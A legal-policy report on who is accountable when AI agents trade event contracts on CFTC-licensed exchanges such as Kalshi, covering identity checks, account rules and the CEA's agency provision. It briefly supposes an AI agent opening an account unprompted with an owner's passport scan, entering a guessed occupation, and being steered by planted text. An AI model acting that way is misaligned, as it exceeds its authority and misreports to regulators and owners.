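# Legal accountability for AI agents that trade on event-contract exchanges

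## Event contracts, the exchanges that list them and the AI agents that trade them

An event contract is a financial contract that pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event occurs and nothing if it does not. The event can be a cut in interest rates, a candidate's election or a team's win in a football game. In the United States these contracts trade on exchanges licensed by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that oversees futures and other derivatives under the Commodity Exchange Act (CEA). Journalists and traders usually call these exchanges prediction markets. Kalshi, the largest prediction market with a CFTC licence, obtained its licence in 2020.

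Professional firms have long used software to trade. By late 2026 ordinary customers could also hand their trading over to an AI agent, which is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions, in this case placing orders and managing an account, without a person approving each one. When an agent breaks a trading rule, someone has to be held responsible, and the rules assume that a person or company is behind every account and decision.

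### What a contract pays

A trader who expects the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates before the end of the year might buy "Yes" at $0.60 in a contract on that event. If the Fed cuts rates by then, the contract pays $1 and the trader makes $0.40. If it does not, the trader loses the $0.60, which is the most the trader can lose, apart from fees. Someone else has bought "No" at $0.40, and whichever of them is right collects the combined $1.

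The price can be read as a probability because a buyer breaks even when the chance of the event equals the price. If the chance of a cut is *p*, the expected profit on the Yes contract is 0.40*p* − 0.60(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.60. Anyone who puts the chance above 60% therefore has a reason to buy Yes, which pushes the price up, and anyone who puts it lower has a reason to buy No, which pushes the price down. The price at which these effects balance is a rough estimate of the odds, weighted by how much money is behind each opinion.

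The estimate is rough partly because of fees. *Prediction markets* (Gerlacher and Cohen, 2026) reports that a trader who accepts a posted price on Kalshi's petrol-price market pays up to $1.75 per 100 contracts. At that rate, the buyer at $0.60 breaks even only if the event has a nearly 62% chance of happening. The paper also cites the statistician Harry Crane's calculation that differences in fees made Kamala Harris's apparent odds in 2024 range from about 46% to 52% across four markets.

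A trader can sell before the outcome is known. If good news lifts the Fed contract to $0.70, a trader who bought at $0.60 can sell for a ten-cent profit, whatever the Fed does later. This profit depends on what other traders come to believe, so the CEA's manipulation offences matter even for events that no trader can influence.

### The path of an order

Several parties handle an order between the person whose money is at stake and the payout, and the CFTC licenses only some of them.

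| Link | What it does | CFTC licence |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Funds the account and sets the AI agent to trade | None needed to trade one's own money |
| AI agent | Picks the contract, the side, the price and the size | None exists |
| API key | Ties the software's order to an account | None; it is a credential |
| Broker | Carries the customer's account and passes on orders | Registration as a futures commission merchant |
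| Exchange | Matches buyers with sellers | Designation as a contract market |
| Clearing house | Holds both stakes and pays the winner | Registration as a derivatives clearing organization |

Software sends orders to an exchange through an application programming interface (API). A valid API key, a secret code sent with each order, identifies the account the order belongs to but not whether a person, a script or a language model composed it. Anyone who obtains the key can trade with it until the owner or the exchange cancels it.

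Traders can reach Kalshi through a broker or directly. Customers of the brokerage app Robinhood can buy Kalshi contracts there alongside stocks, with a registered firm standing between them and the exchange. A trader can also hold an account at Kalshi itself, as a "Self-Clearing Member" under its rulebook (a "direct member" in the following sections). When an AI agent trades through a direct member's account, the exchange is the first licensed business to receive the order.

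That gap may close. In early December 2026 the CFTC proposed tighter marketing, incentive and clearing rules for retail trading (Mitic, 2026, *CFTC Proposes Tighter Rules for Prediction Market Trading*). The proposal would add a registered broker to retail direct clearing (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Proposes Marketing and Incentive Rules for Exchanges*). In November the CFTC finalised a separate rule that will require exchanges to collect data on traders' identity (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*).

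### Fixed algorithms, learned strategies and language models

People use "AI trading" to describe programs that have little in common, and the differences matter a lot when a lawyer asks who decided on a trade.

A fixed algorithm follows rules that somebody wrote, such as buying Yes contracts on a rate cut when the price is below $0.55, selling them when it is above $0.65, and never holding more than 500. It places the same orders given the same prices. If an order turns out to be unlawful, an investigator can find the line of code that produced it and ask its author what the line was for.

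To build a learned strategy, a developer chooses a goal, such as profit after fees, and training data instead of writing the trading rule. A training process then adjusts the program's internal numbers over many simulated or historical trades until the program scores well on that goal. The developer may never have thought of the resulting tactic. Reading the code is not much help, because the program's behaviour depends on thousands or millions of unlabelled numbers.

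A language-model agent starts from a plain-language instruction, such as "trade the Fed contracts with this $2,000 and be careful". A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, turns the instruction into steps. It looks up news, checks prices, places an order through the API and uses the result to choose its next step. The same instruction can lead to different orders on different days. The orders also depend on the text the model reads while working. Strangers wrote some of that text, and a few of them may have written it to steer trading software. The owner's instruction is easy to find afterwards, but it may contain almost nothing about the trade in dispute.

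Real products mix these types. A language model can write a fixed algorithm and then play no further part, or it can decide when to switch on a learned strategy. The product's label therefore matters much less than which component chose the order in question and what a person had approved by then.

### What AI agents do on these markets in late 2026

Automation came to event contracts through market makers, the traders who post prices for others to accept. An exchange only matches buyers with sellers, so without posted prices nobody can trade. Some market makers are individuals, and others are firms such as Susquehanna and Jump Trading. Gerlacher and Cohen describe market makers as using pricing models, automated trading and dedicated technical access to the exchange. Speed matters because when news breaks, faster traders can profit by accepting a market maker's outdated offer before it is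 withdrawn. Exchanges give market makers lower fees and faster, more detailed data through their APIs in return for posting prices.

The newer development is a product for individual investors. On 23 September 2026 Public, a New York investing app with millions of users, announced that its customers could set AI agents to trade Kalshi's contracts. *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes how the product works. The customer describes a strategy in ordinary words, and Public's chatbot turns it into fixed rules and displays them as a visual plan. The rules can send an alert when the odds change, buy and sell automatically, or use event-contract prices as a signal for trading other investments. Once the customer has reviewed and approved the plan, it runs as fixed code that cannot trade outside the approved conditions. Kalshi supplies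 the contracts and handles the trades.

Public calls these AI agents, and in one sense they are, since the customer does not approve each order. But the language model only writes a fixed algorithm, which places the orders after the customer has approved its rules. This is close to the easiest case for assigning responsibility, because the approved plan records what the customer agreed to. Responsibility could still be disputed if the customer approved the plan without understanding it, or if the code does not match the picture the customer was shown.

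Kalshi lets members connect any kind of software to its API to trade, so an owner can instead give an API key to a general-purpose language-model agent. There may then be no visual plan, no approval step and no fixed conditions beyond any limits the owner set. Most of the hard questions in the later sections come from this arrangement.

It is hard to say how much AI agents trade. Grigera Naón does not report how many customers or orders Public's product has, and the exchanges' volume figures do not separate AI agents' orders from other orders.

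### How large the market is

Trading has grown quickly. According to Gerlacher and Cohen, Kalshi's volume in 2025 was $23.8 billion, and Polymarket, an exchange that runs on cryptocurrency, had more than $27 billion. Kalshi handled about $142 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Gouker (2026) in *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings*. That is roughly six times its total for all of 2025. About $68 billion of the quarter's volume involved parlays, which combine several bets into one.

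These numbers overstate the money at risk. Gerlacher and Cohen point out that a contract bought for five cents counts as a full dollar of volume, and counts again when it changes hands or pays out. They quote an estimate by the research firm Eilers and Krejcik that all US prediction markets together took in the equivalent of $2 billion in stakes in March 2026, when Kalshi's sports contracts alone had a volume of just under $10 billion. Estimating how much customers staked therefore means dividing volume by at least five, and probably by more where parlays are common, because a bet that needs several things to go right costs little per dollar of payout.

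According to Gouker's figures, Robinhood's customers traded $16.4 billion in the quarter. Even if all of that went to Kalshi, it would be less than 12% of Kalshi's volume. The investment bank Piper Sandler had earlier put Robinhood's share at 25% to 35%. The rest of Kalshi's volume comes through other routes, including other brokers, direct members and market makers, so a rule aimed at one large broker would miss most of the trading.

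### Who regulates the contracts

The CFTC maintains that it alone regulates event contracts on its exchanges. Event contracts are derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) gives the example of a wheat future, whose value depends on the price of wheat. State gambling regulators and attorneys general argue that a contract on a football game is a sports bet and should be subject to state licensing, taxes and age limits. Most states with sports betting require customers to be 21, while the exchanges accept traders at 18. The two sides are litigating the dispute.

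In October 2026 the CFTC moved to affirm in its rules its "exclusive jurisdiction" over contracts on sports, politics and culture, according to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*. *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition* (Tupikova, 2026) describes two measures. The first, which took effect on publication, removes licensed sportsbooks from the definition of a swap, a class of derivative that the CEA covers. The second, a proposal, would write event contracts into that definition. Together they address a problem created by the agency's own argument. If a contract on a game is a swap, an ordinary bet on the same game looks like one too, and the CEA forbids the public to trade swaps outside an exchange.

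A second line of rulemaking concerns which contracts an exchange may list. Exchanges can list a contract without prior approval by certifying that it complies with the law. According to the CFTC's March 2026 notice, which asked for comments ahead of any proposal, exchanges used to list about five event contracts a year but certified about 1,600 in 2025. The agency can refuse a contract under the CEA's "Special Rule". Cleary Gottlieb's *The CFTC Proposes Rules in Connection With the Special Rule* explains that the agency may find a contract contrary to the public interest when its subject is gaming, war, terrorism, assassination, illegal conduct, or anything the agency has classed by rule as similar. The CFTC has used this power unevenly. According to the history published with its June proposal (CFTC, 2026), it approved contracts on box-office receipts in 2010, but refused contracts from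 the exchange Nadex in 2012 and from Kalshi in 2023. Kalshi challenged that refusal in court and won in 2024. In February 2026, the CFTC withdrew a 2024 proposal that would have barred election and sports contracts as a class (CFTC, 2026).

The June proposal, by contrast, would let the CFTC prohibit a contract only after a 90-day review and an explicit finding against it, according to DeFi Rate's *CFTC Prediction Markets Rule Defines Gaming*. Shaw (2026) objects in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets* that contracts the agency failed to review would be approved by default, and that a later Commission would find this hard to undo. The agency approved a final rule on the subject on 4 December, amending its Regulation 40.11 and adding an appendix, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). None of this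 binds the courts in the dispute with the states. If the courts decided that sports contracts are not swaps, state gambling law would govern much of the trading that the CEA governs now.

### Why responsibility must land on someone else

Whichever regulator prevails will need a defendant, and an AI agent cannot be one. The CEA's definition of a "person" lists individuals, associations, partnerships, corporations and trusts, but not software. An AI agent cannot answer a lawsuit, has no money of its own to pay a fine, and holds no licence that the CFTC could revoke. Corporations are also artificial, but legislatures made them legal persons with assets and officers that a court can reach, which Congress has not done for software.

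The word "agent" can mislead here, because in law an agent is a person who acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and can bind that principal. When a human employee places a forbidden order for an employer, the authorities can often pursue both of them. If an AI agent places the order instead, they cannot pursue the agent, so nobody is held accountable unless the owner, developer, broker or exchange is legally responsible. The search for a responsible person starts with the account, since every order that reaches an exchange is attached to one.

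## Establishing whose account it is

The name on an account is only as reliable as the "know your customer" (KYC) checks behind it. Federal anti-money-laundering law requires brokers to carry out these checks. Exchanges that admit traders directly have so far relied mostly on their own rulebooks, though the CFTC's November 2026 data rule will change that.

### Opening an account at the exchange

Rule 3.1 of Kalshi's January 2025 rulebook requires an applicant for direct membership to "Be a Person", which the rulebook defines as "a natural person or entity" (Kalshi, 2025). People and companies qualify, but software does not. An AI agent therefore cannot hold a Kalshi account itself, and any account it trades through belongs to someone else.

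The applicant then has to prove who they are. Kalshi can ask for any information or documents it thinks necessary to verify identity and run a criminal background check, and it excludes anyone on a US sanctions list. Applicants must deposit from and withdraw to an account in their own name at a US financial institution, though people who live abroad can use a foreign bank that can deal with Kalshi's clearing house. The bank requirement is probably the most useful of these checks. US banks must identify their own customers, so an impostor has to pass the bank's identity check as well as the exchange's, and the bank also has records of the payments.

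The applicant then certifies that they are old enough, that they have read, understood and agreed to the rulebook and related agreements, and that they will trade only for themselves and not as an intermediary. The last promise concerns whose money is at stake and who benefits, not how the applicant picks trades, so using software does not break it.

An applicant who submits the form agrees to Kalshi's rules and to membership of the clearing house. A direct member may have only one account. Kalshi may return the balance and close the account if it discovers that anyone other than the person named on the application completed it. Members must replace an email address that stops working within 24 hours and update other details from their application within five days of a change.

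Rule 3.1 does not require applicants to disclose that software will do the trading, so someone who plans to hand the account to an AI agent right away can truthfully meet every condition without mentioning it. Kalshi could ask, since it can request any information it considers relevant, and a member who answered would then have to keep the answer up to date.

These rules change often. Kalshi's *DCM Notice of Market Emergency and Emergency Rule Filing* (2026), for instance, dates from July 2026, so resolving a dispute over a particular account requires the version in force when the owner applied. Polymarket US has its own rulebook, so Kalshi's wording doesn't apply there. Its legal name is QCX LLC, according to Willkie's *CFTC Staff Issues Uniform No-Action Position on Swap Reporting for Event Contracts* (2026). Traders may also reach Polymarket US through a broker. CFTC staff once made regulatory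 relief conditional on having no broker between the exchange and its traders, but *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* (Kalbag, Hinkle and colleagues, 2026) reports that the staff later dropped that condition.

### Opening an account through a broker

Identity checks on a broker's customers are more closely regulated. The Treasury and the CFTC issued a customer identification rule for futures brokers in 2003 under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. The broker must collect each customer's name, address and identification number (usually a Social Security number for an American), plus a date of birth if the customer is an individual. It must then verify enough of this information to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is, either by inspecting documents, by checking the details against credit bureaus and other databases, or both.

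Under the main federal rule on identity checks, the customer is the person who opens the account. The draft rule also covered people with authority to trade in someone else's account, but the final version left them out, so the check applies to the account's owner and not to any other person or AI agent that trades in it. This choice made sense when the person with trading authority was typically a relative or a professional adviser.

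An older CFTC rule, Regulation 1.37, comes closer. A broker must record the customer's name, address and occupation, along with the name of any other person who guarantees the account or controls its trading. If a customer hands the account to a firm that runs an AI agent and decides how it trades, the broker must record the firm's name. If the customer runs the agent personally, no other person has control, and the broker can correctly leave that entry blank. The CFTC's customer protection rules also assume that the trader is a person. They define a customer as "any person trading, intending to trade", or seeking advice about trading, according to the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations.

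Before a customer can trade on Kalshi through a broker, the broker must document that the customer knows about and acknowledges the rulebook. The broker also guarantees its customers' transactions, which gives it a financial reason to know who they are. The limit of one account does not apply to these customers. They can have accounts with several brokers, and a direct account too, if they disclose them all to Kalshi. Kalshi applies its position limits to a customer's combined accounts.

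### Whether federal law makes exchanges check identity

Under the Bank Secrecy Act regulations administered by the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), futures brokers, banks and securities brokers must have a customer identification programme, but CFTC-licensed exchanges and clearing houses need not. Congress and the Treasury wrote these rules when the public could reach a futures exchange only through a broker, so a second check at the exchange would have added little.

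Kalshi does run its own checks, and its members agree that it may share "Know Your Customer or Anti-Money Laundering" information with its clearing house and banking partner. But the legal consequences of a failed check depend on where the duty to check comes from. A broker that accepts an obviously false identity may have broken a federal rule that prescribes what it had to collect, while an exchange that does the same has departed from its own rulebook. The CFTC can still act, because exchanges must enforce their own rules, but it has to argue from that general duty and from a rulebook in which Kalshi reserved a lot of discretion for itself.

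The CFTC has known about this difference for some time. According to Kalbag and colleagues, its staff asked for public comment on the issues raised by clearing retail trades without an intermediary. The agency's December 2026 proposal to add a registered broker to that arrangement would largely remove the difference, because the customer identification rule would apply to the broker.

### The CFTC's new trader files

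The CFTC has also approached the problem through its data rules. Under the old rules, an exchange (abbreviated DCM in law) had to give the agency data identifying a trader only "if the [DCM] maintains such data", according to the CFTC proposal quoted in Breen's *CFTC Proposes Employer, Occupation Reporting Requirement for Prediction Market Traders*. The agency explained that it had not needed more while trading came through intermediaries that also reported on large traders. Event contracts attract more retail traders who use no intermediary.

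The final rule of 23 November 2026 adds section 16.03(g) to the CFTC's regulations. According to *The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent. Now Every Trader Gets a File* (Gayed, 2026), exchanges must submit customer account files by 9 a.m. each day with every trader's name, physical address, email address, phone number, occupation and employer. The files must also identify anyone who guarantees the account or has a financial interest of at least 10% in it. Seward & Kissel's *CFTC Publishes Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Prediction Markets* summarises the July proposal as also covering 10% interests in the trader, which would bring in the owners of a company that trades.

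The rule covers fully collateralised contracts, such as the ordinary $1 contract, where the clearing house holds both stakes from the start.

Settlement reports and public trade data start on 29 January 2027, the date Tupikova gives for the new reporting system. That is 60 days after publication, so the rule appeared in the Federal Register on 30 November 2026. The proposal would have allowed only 60 days for everything except large-trader reporting, but the rule gives exchanges 12 months to submit the trader files, until about 30 November 2027. For most of 2027, the CFTC will therefore still depend on whatever identity data each exchange has chosen to keep.

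The employer field is mainly meant to catch insiders. CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes event-contract reporting rule, ends no-action relief* (2026) gives the agency's reasoning that knowing where traders work helps to spot people with inside information or influence over an outcome. Kalshi had already announced employment checks for selected high-risk markets, according to Breen, and the new rule makes the information a standard requirement. The field is less useful when an AI agent trades, because the file will contain the owner's employer but not the employer of the developer who built the agent or supplies it with data, even if the developer is the one with inside knowledge.

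Gayed, Breen and Seward & Kissel list no field that records who or what controls the trading. The CFTC will therefore receive the same kind of file on a customer who clicks every order by hand and on one who has not looked at the account since giving an AI agent the key. The detailed format is in a guidebook that the agency published with the rule. According to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Data Reporting for Certain Event Contracts* (2026), the guidebook covers a "Customer Account Reference" as well as the event-contract files. An exchange should check the guidebook's list of fields before concluding that it can leave automation out of its reports. A code to identify the AI agent itself would be a separate measure.

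For large traders, the CFTC's ownership and control forms identify an account's controller, whom the rules define as a natural person who actually directs the trading. The form for an account run by an AI agent must therefore name a human, but the definition does not settle whether that is the owner who wrote the instruction or an engineer who adjusts the software. Few retail accounts will raise this problem. Seward & Kissel report that the CFTC proposed a threshold of 125,000 contracts expressly to exclude the vast majority of retail traders.

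The rules fit together as follows.

| Rule | Who must comply | What it captures | Who controls the trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identification rule | Brokers | Name, address, date of birth, identification number | Generally not recorded |
| Regulation 1.37 | Brokers | Name, address, occupation, guarantors | Recorded if it is another person |
| Kalshi's Rule 3.1 | Direct members | Whatever Kalshi asks for to verify identity | No standing requirement to disclose |
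| Section 16.03(g) | Exchanges, from about 30 November 2027 | Contact details, occupation, employer, guarantors, 10% interests | Not among the reported fields |
| Ownership and control forms | Firms reporting on large accounts | Owners and controllers | Recorded, as a natural person |

### A person opens the account and hands over the key

In the simplest and most common arrangement, the owner applies in their own name, passes the checks, creates an API key and gives it to an AI agent. This meets every condition in Rule 3.1 when the account is opened, because the applicant is a person and filled in the form, the bank account is theirs, and they are trading their own money for their own benefit.

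The checks happen only once, and the key can later pass to someone else. Suppose the owner lets a friend's AI agent use the account, and the friend puts up the money and keeps most of the profit. The owner is now trading for somebody else and has broken the certification, even though the name, address and bank account on file are still correct. Section 16.03(g) would also require the exchange to identify the friend, whose financial interest is over 10%. The exchange will know about the friend only if the owner reports the change or the payments reveal it.

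A customer who pays a software company $30 a month for an AI agent is still trading for themselves if they keep the gains and bear the losses. A company that takes 20% of the profits is harder to classify. It does not own the positions, but its right to a share of the profits looks a lot like a 10% financial interest. Trading services commonly charge this way, so exchanges will need an answer before the first files are due.

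### An AI agent fills in the application

An owner could give a language-model agent that can use a web browser a scan of a passport, a bank statement and the instruction "open me a Kalshi account", and the agent could complete the application form. Kalshi may close an account if the application was "completed by anyone other than the Person identified" on it, but that wording can be read in two ways.

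On the narrower reading, "anyone" means another person or company. The AI agent is neither, so the owner has completed the form with the help of software, much as people do when a browser fills in their address. The other reading is based on the rule's purpose. Kalshi wants applicants to make the certifications personally, including that they have read and understood the rulebook. An owner who never saw the form cannot truthfully certify that.

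The narrower reading fits the text better, because software falls outside the rulebook's definition of a person. It also fits the rule's likely aim of stopping people from opening accounts in other people's names. But the owner cannot rely on it completely, since Kalshi would be the first to interpret the rule and can close the account. A cautious owner would let the AI agent fill in the boxes, then read the result and submit it personally.

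The contract itself is less doubtful. Under Kalshi's *Member Agreement*, clicking "I accept" is legally equivalent to signing by hand. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract does not fail merely because an "electronic agent" (an automated program) took part in forming it, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. An owner who asked the AI agent for an account easily meets this condition. It is much less clear that an owner meets it after only telling the agent to "find a way to profit from the Fed meeting", if the agent then found the owner's passport scan in a folder and opened an account unprompted. The law of attribution determines whether such an owner becomes responsible for the orders, perhaps by keeping the profits.

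An account in the right name can still contain false information. A language model that does not know its owner's occupation may enter a plausible guess in the occupation field, which the CFTC uses to look for insiders. The CEA makes it a crime to wilfully give false information to an exchange that is carrying out its official duties. An owner who never saw the guess did not act wilfully when the AI agent submitted it, but that defence weakens once the owner notices the error and does not correct it.

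If the documents belong to someone who has not agreed to their use, the application breaks the rule under any reading, because it misidentifies the applicant. Whoever gave the AI agent the documents has very likely committed identity fraud.

### A company holds the account

Since an entity counts as a person, an owner can form a limited liability company, open a bank account for it and apply in its name. This also meets Rule 3.1, as long as the company trades its own money. Owners have ordinary reasons to do this, because a company can protect their other assets from trading losses and makes it easier for several people to invest together.

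A company account also puts a second name between the AI agent and a human being, so the checks have to identify the people behind the company. Since 2018 FinCEN has required banks and brokers to identify each individual who owns 25% or more of a company customer, plus one individual with significant responsibility for running it. A direct member's company is subject to this check at its bank, even though the exchange doesn't have to perform it. The CFTC's 10% threshold covers smaller owners. If six people each own a sixth of a company, about 17%, all six exceed the CFTC's threshold but none reaches the bank's. The state that registers the company may not know who owns it, and since March 2025 FinCEN has exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to the federal government.

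The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has described a way to create a limited liability company with no human members. A founder sets up the company, writes an operating agreement that commits it to follow a program's decisions, and then leaves. Critics doubt that courts would accept the result, and many state laws dissolve a company that stays without members for a set period, often 90 days. Such a company would count as an "entity" under Kalshi's definition and would have no 10% owner to report. It would still struggle to get a bank account, because the bank must record a living person who runs the company.

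Kalshi also defines an "Authorized Trader" as a natural person who is an employee or agent of a member and has the exchange's approval, so an AI agent cannot be one. If a company names an employee as its authorised trader and then lets an AI agent place the orders, investigators have a person's name, but that employee may know very little about the trades.

Companies also weaken the one-account limit. Each company is a separate legal person, so on a literal reading of the limit, an owner with ten companies could open ten accounts. Kalshi's position limits partly address this, because they count positions that a member controls as well as those it holds. The new trader files should also expose the simplest case, in which all ten companies list the same owner. An owner who persuades ten friends to act as shareholders on paper would be much harder to find.

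### How the checks fail

Most online identity checks compare the details an applicant enters with existing database records. A match shows that the details belong together but not that they belong to the applicant, which is why stolen details work so well. FinCEN found that about 1.6 million of the suspicious-activity reports that financial institutions filed for 2021, or 42%, concerned identity. These reports covered $212 billion in suspicious activity, and 69% of them involved someone impersonating another person. They are reports of suspicion from across the financial system, and few concern trading accounts, but they show how much suspected identity abuse reaches banks' compliance departments.

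A gambling case from early 2026 is closer to event contracts. Federal prosecutors in Connecticut charged two men with using the stolen identities of about 3,000 people to open accounts at FanDuel and other betting sites, where they sought the bonuses offered to new customers. Prosecutors alleged that the men made about $3 million over several years and subscribed to background-check services so that they could answer the sites' verification questions about the victims. The case suggests how much work fraud on this scale used to take. A language-model agent can easily look up such answers and type them into a form, so labour no longer limits the number of accounts as it did.

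A synthetic identity is harder to detect because there may be no victim to complain. The fraudster combines a real Social Security number, often a child's, with an invented name and date of birth and applies for credit. Lenders refuse the application, but it can cause a credit bureau to open a file. After a few small loans, the file looks like a real person's, and later database checks match it. In 2013, federal prosecutors in New Jersey charged 18 people over a credit card scheme with more than 7,000 false identities and at least $200 million in losses. An event-contract account offers less to steal, since the trader must put up the whole stake in advance, and its main value to a fraudster is in hiding who is trading.

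Many firms now ask applicants for a photograph of an identity document and a live picture of their face. An AI agent working alone cannot supply a genuine face, so a human usually has to take part. But the check is becoming less reliable. FinCEN warned in November 2024 that criminals were using generative AI to alter or create identity documents and photographs, and that some had opened accounts with them.

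None of these defences works against a rented account, where a real person passes every check honestly, or nearly so, and then lets someone else use the account. The practice is well documented in remote work. In November 2025 three American men pleaded guilty to lending their identities to overseas IT workers, who used them to get jobs at US companies that paid about $1.28 million in salaries. One of the men received more than $51,000 and the other two less than $5,000 each, so a verified American identity can be cheap to rent.

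Someone who rents another person's exchange account doesn't have to defeat an identity check, but the account holder breaks the promise to trade only for themselves. Requiring a bank account in the member's own name helps trace the arrangement, because the renter has to send money to the account holder and get the profits back, and both payments go through a bank.

Payment records can help identify accounts with a common owner, but linking them can take specialist work even when one person owns them all. During the 2024 presidential election, a French trader known as Théo bet on Donald Trump through several accounts on Polymarket's offshore market, where users traded from cryptocurrency wallets and did not have to identify themselves. Journalists first linked four accounts to him. The analysis firm Chainalysis later connected 11, with combined profits of about $85 million, by studying how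 he funded and traded through them. Polymarket said it had found no sign of manipulation.

An AI agent makes it easier to trade through many people's accounts and harder to tell whose trades they are. If one agent traded through 40 people's accounts, each holding 100,000 contracts on the same event, the combined position would be 4 million contracts and could pay up to $4 million, yet no single account would reach the 125,000-contract threshold in the CFTC's proposal. Identical orders could come from two different arrangements. One person might have supplied the money and be collecting the profits, in which case the 40 account holders have lent out their names. Or 40 strangers might each have subscribed to the same software and be trading their own savings, in which case they did nothing wrong in opening their accounts.

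The daily files will help tell the two apart if the person behind the accounts is careless. A phone number, postal address or name in the 10% field that appears on several accounts would stand out, even across exchanges. If the renter is careful, the CFTC would have to rely on the 40 account holders to declare who else has an interest in their accounts. To keep the arrangement hidden, all 40 would have to answer falsely, and any one of them could later name the renter to investigators.

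## Attributing the AI agent's orders to a person

Knowing whose account an AI agent uses settles most disputes about money, because the account holder has agreed by contract to be responsible for orders placed through it. It helps less in establishing wrongdoing, because the CFTC is not a party to that contract. If an order is illegal, the agency still has to show that a person committed the violation.

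### What the account holder has agreed to

Under Rule 5.4 of Kalshi's January 2025 rulebook, a direct member is responsible for "any and all Order entries" that Kalshi confirms for the member's account and accepts. The rule assigns responsibility by account, so the member is responsible even for an order that a language model wrote unsupervised.

Rule 5.2, which covers log-in details, applies less clearly to AI agents. It makes the member liable for losses from trades executed "by any Person, authorized or not, using its ID and password". Software is not a person under the rulebook, and an AI agent normally uses an API key, not a password. An owner could therefore argue that Rule 5.2 does not cover trades made by the owner's own software.

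Rule 5.4 closes this gap for orders, because it applies regardless of who or what sent them. An owner would have little to gain in practice from arguing that being "responsible" for an order is weaker than being "liable for all costs and any losses", the wording in Rule 5.2. Before executing a trade, Kalshi checks that the account can cover the maximum loss, and it then has the clearing house take the money. An owner who disputes responsibility has therefore already paid and needs a rule that entitles them to a refund. Rule 5.2 weighs against a refund, because in it Kalshi disclaims all responsibility for unauthorised transactions, without mentioning who or what made them.

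An AI agent can also use an account for things other than orders, such as asking other members for a quote, which becomes an order only after both sides confirm. Clause 4.2 of Kalshi's Developer Agreement, which binds everyone who uses the API, covers these actions by making members responsible for "all use that occurs under your account and API login", authorised or not. This leaves only a small gap. If an AI agent logs in through the website with the owner's password and never uses the API, Rule 5.4 covers its orders, but no provision clearly covers its other actions. Kalshi could fix this by adding "or software" to Rule 5.2.

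Rule 5.4 also requires members who send orders or other messages, "whether manually or via automated functionality", to have adequate controls to prevent excessive messaging and other activity that could harm or disrupt Kalshi. The rule does not define "adequate", and it protects the exchange rather than other traders. The Developer Agreement more specifically requires members to limit how often their software retries a failed request and to monitor the software to make sure it behaves as expected. An owner who gives an AI agent a key and leaves it running unattended has arguably broken the monitoring clause, even if every trade is lawful.

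Under Kalshi's Member Agreement, each order counts as a new promise that the member is complying with the CEA and the CFTC's regulations. If an AI agent places an illegal order, its owner has broken this promise even if they didn't know about the order. Kalshi can then suspend the account without proving intent.

These contracts are harder to comply with when an AI agent runs on someone else's computers. Members promise not to let "any person not identified to Kalshi" use its services. The promise does not apply to software on the owner's laptop, because software is not a person, but a company that hosts the agent and holds the key is a person with the means to trade. The Developer Agreement also limits the API to a member's own trading and forbids sublicensing it to third parties. An owner who signs up for a hosted service that Kalshi does not know about may therefore be in breach before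 the first trade.

When a customer trades through a broker, Rule 5.5 makes the broker responsible to Kalshi for the orders it passes on. The broker's own terms then shift that responsibility to the customer. Robinhood does this with the accounts for customers' AI agents that it introduced in 2026. In *Trading with your agent*, it tells customers that "all investment decisions are yours". Under its *Put institutional power to work*, customers authorise third-party AI agents to trade "on your behalf", assume all the risk, and accept that Robinhood does not supervise the software. The accounts allow only share purchases so far, but brokers will probably write similar terms for event contracts.

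Those two phrases imply different legal theories. Someone who trades on your behalf sounds like a legal agent, but if every decision is yours, the AI agent is only a tool. Robinhood does not have to choose between them, because the customer bears the losses under either theory. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) compared the terms of Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull, and found that all five place the risk of investment decisions on the customer.

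### Legal agent or tool under the Commodity Exchange Act

The choice between those theories matters more for violations of the CEA. Under the statute's rule on principals and their legal agents, now at 7 U.S.C. 2(a)(1)(B), whatever an "official, agent, or other person acting for" an individual or company does within the scope of "his employment or office" also counts as the act of that individual or company. The rule dates from 1922, according to the history printed in the U.S. Code (1999). The CFTC's Regulation 1.2, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), repeats it almost word for word, and the eCFR's *General Regulations Under the Commodity Exchange Act* still listed the regulation in mid-2026.

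A principal's ignorance is not a defense under this rule. In *Rosenthal v. CFTC* (1986), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that it makes principals liable even when they are not at fault, as long as the legal agent was acting within the scope of the job.

The CFTC would benefit if an AI agent counted as an "other person acting for" its owner, and this reading has some support. The CEA's list of persons begins with "includes", so the term can cover entities that aren't listed. Congress also wanted to stop traders from avoiding liability by having someone else place their orders.

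But the rest of the provision makes sense only for people and organisations. Software has no "employment or office". The rule also makes the legal agent liable alongside the principal, and liability is meaningless for software, which cannot own money or appear in court. Everything on the CEA's list of persons can own money and appear in court.

The reading would also give owners a defence. Suppose an owner tells an AI agent to trade contracts on the Federal Reserve, and it places an illegal order on a football game instead. If the agent were an employee, the owner could argue that football was outside the scope of the job. Courts usually test such arguments by asking whether the employee meant to serve the employer at all, and nobody knows how to answer that question about a language model.

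The alternative is to treat the AI agent as a tool, so that its orders are the owner's own acts and 2(a)(1)(B) is unnecessary. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) takes this view. It is one of the American Law Institute's summaries of the common law, which US courts often follow. Under the Restatement, a legal agent must be a person, meaning someone who can hold rights and owe duties. Computer programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", even if they malfunction in ways neither the designer nor the user expected.

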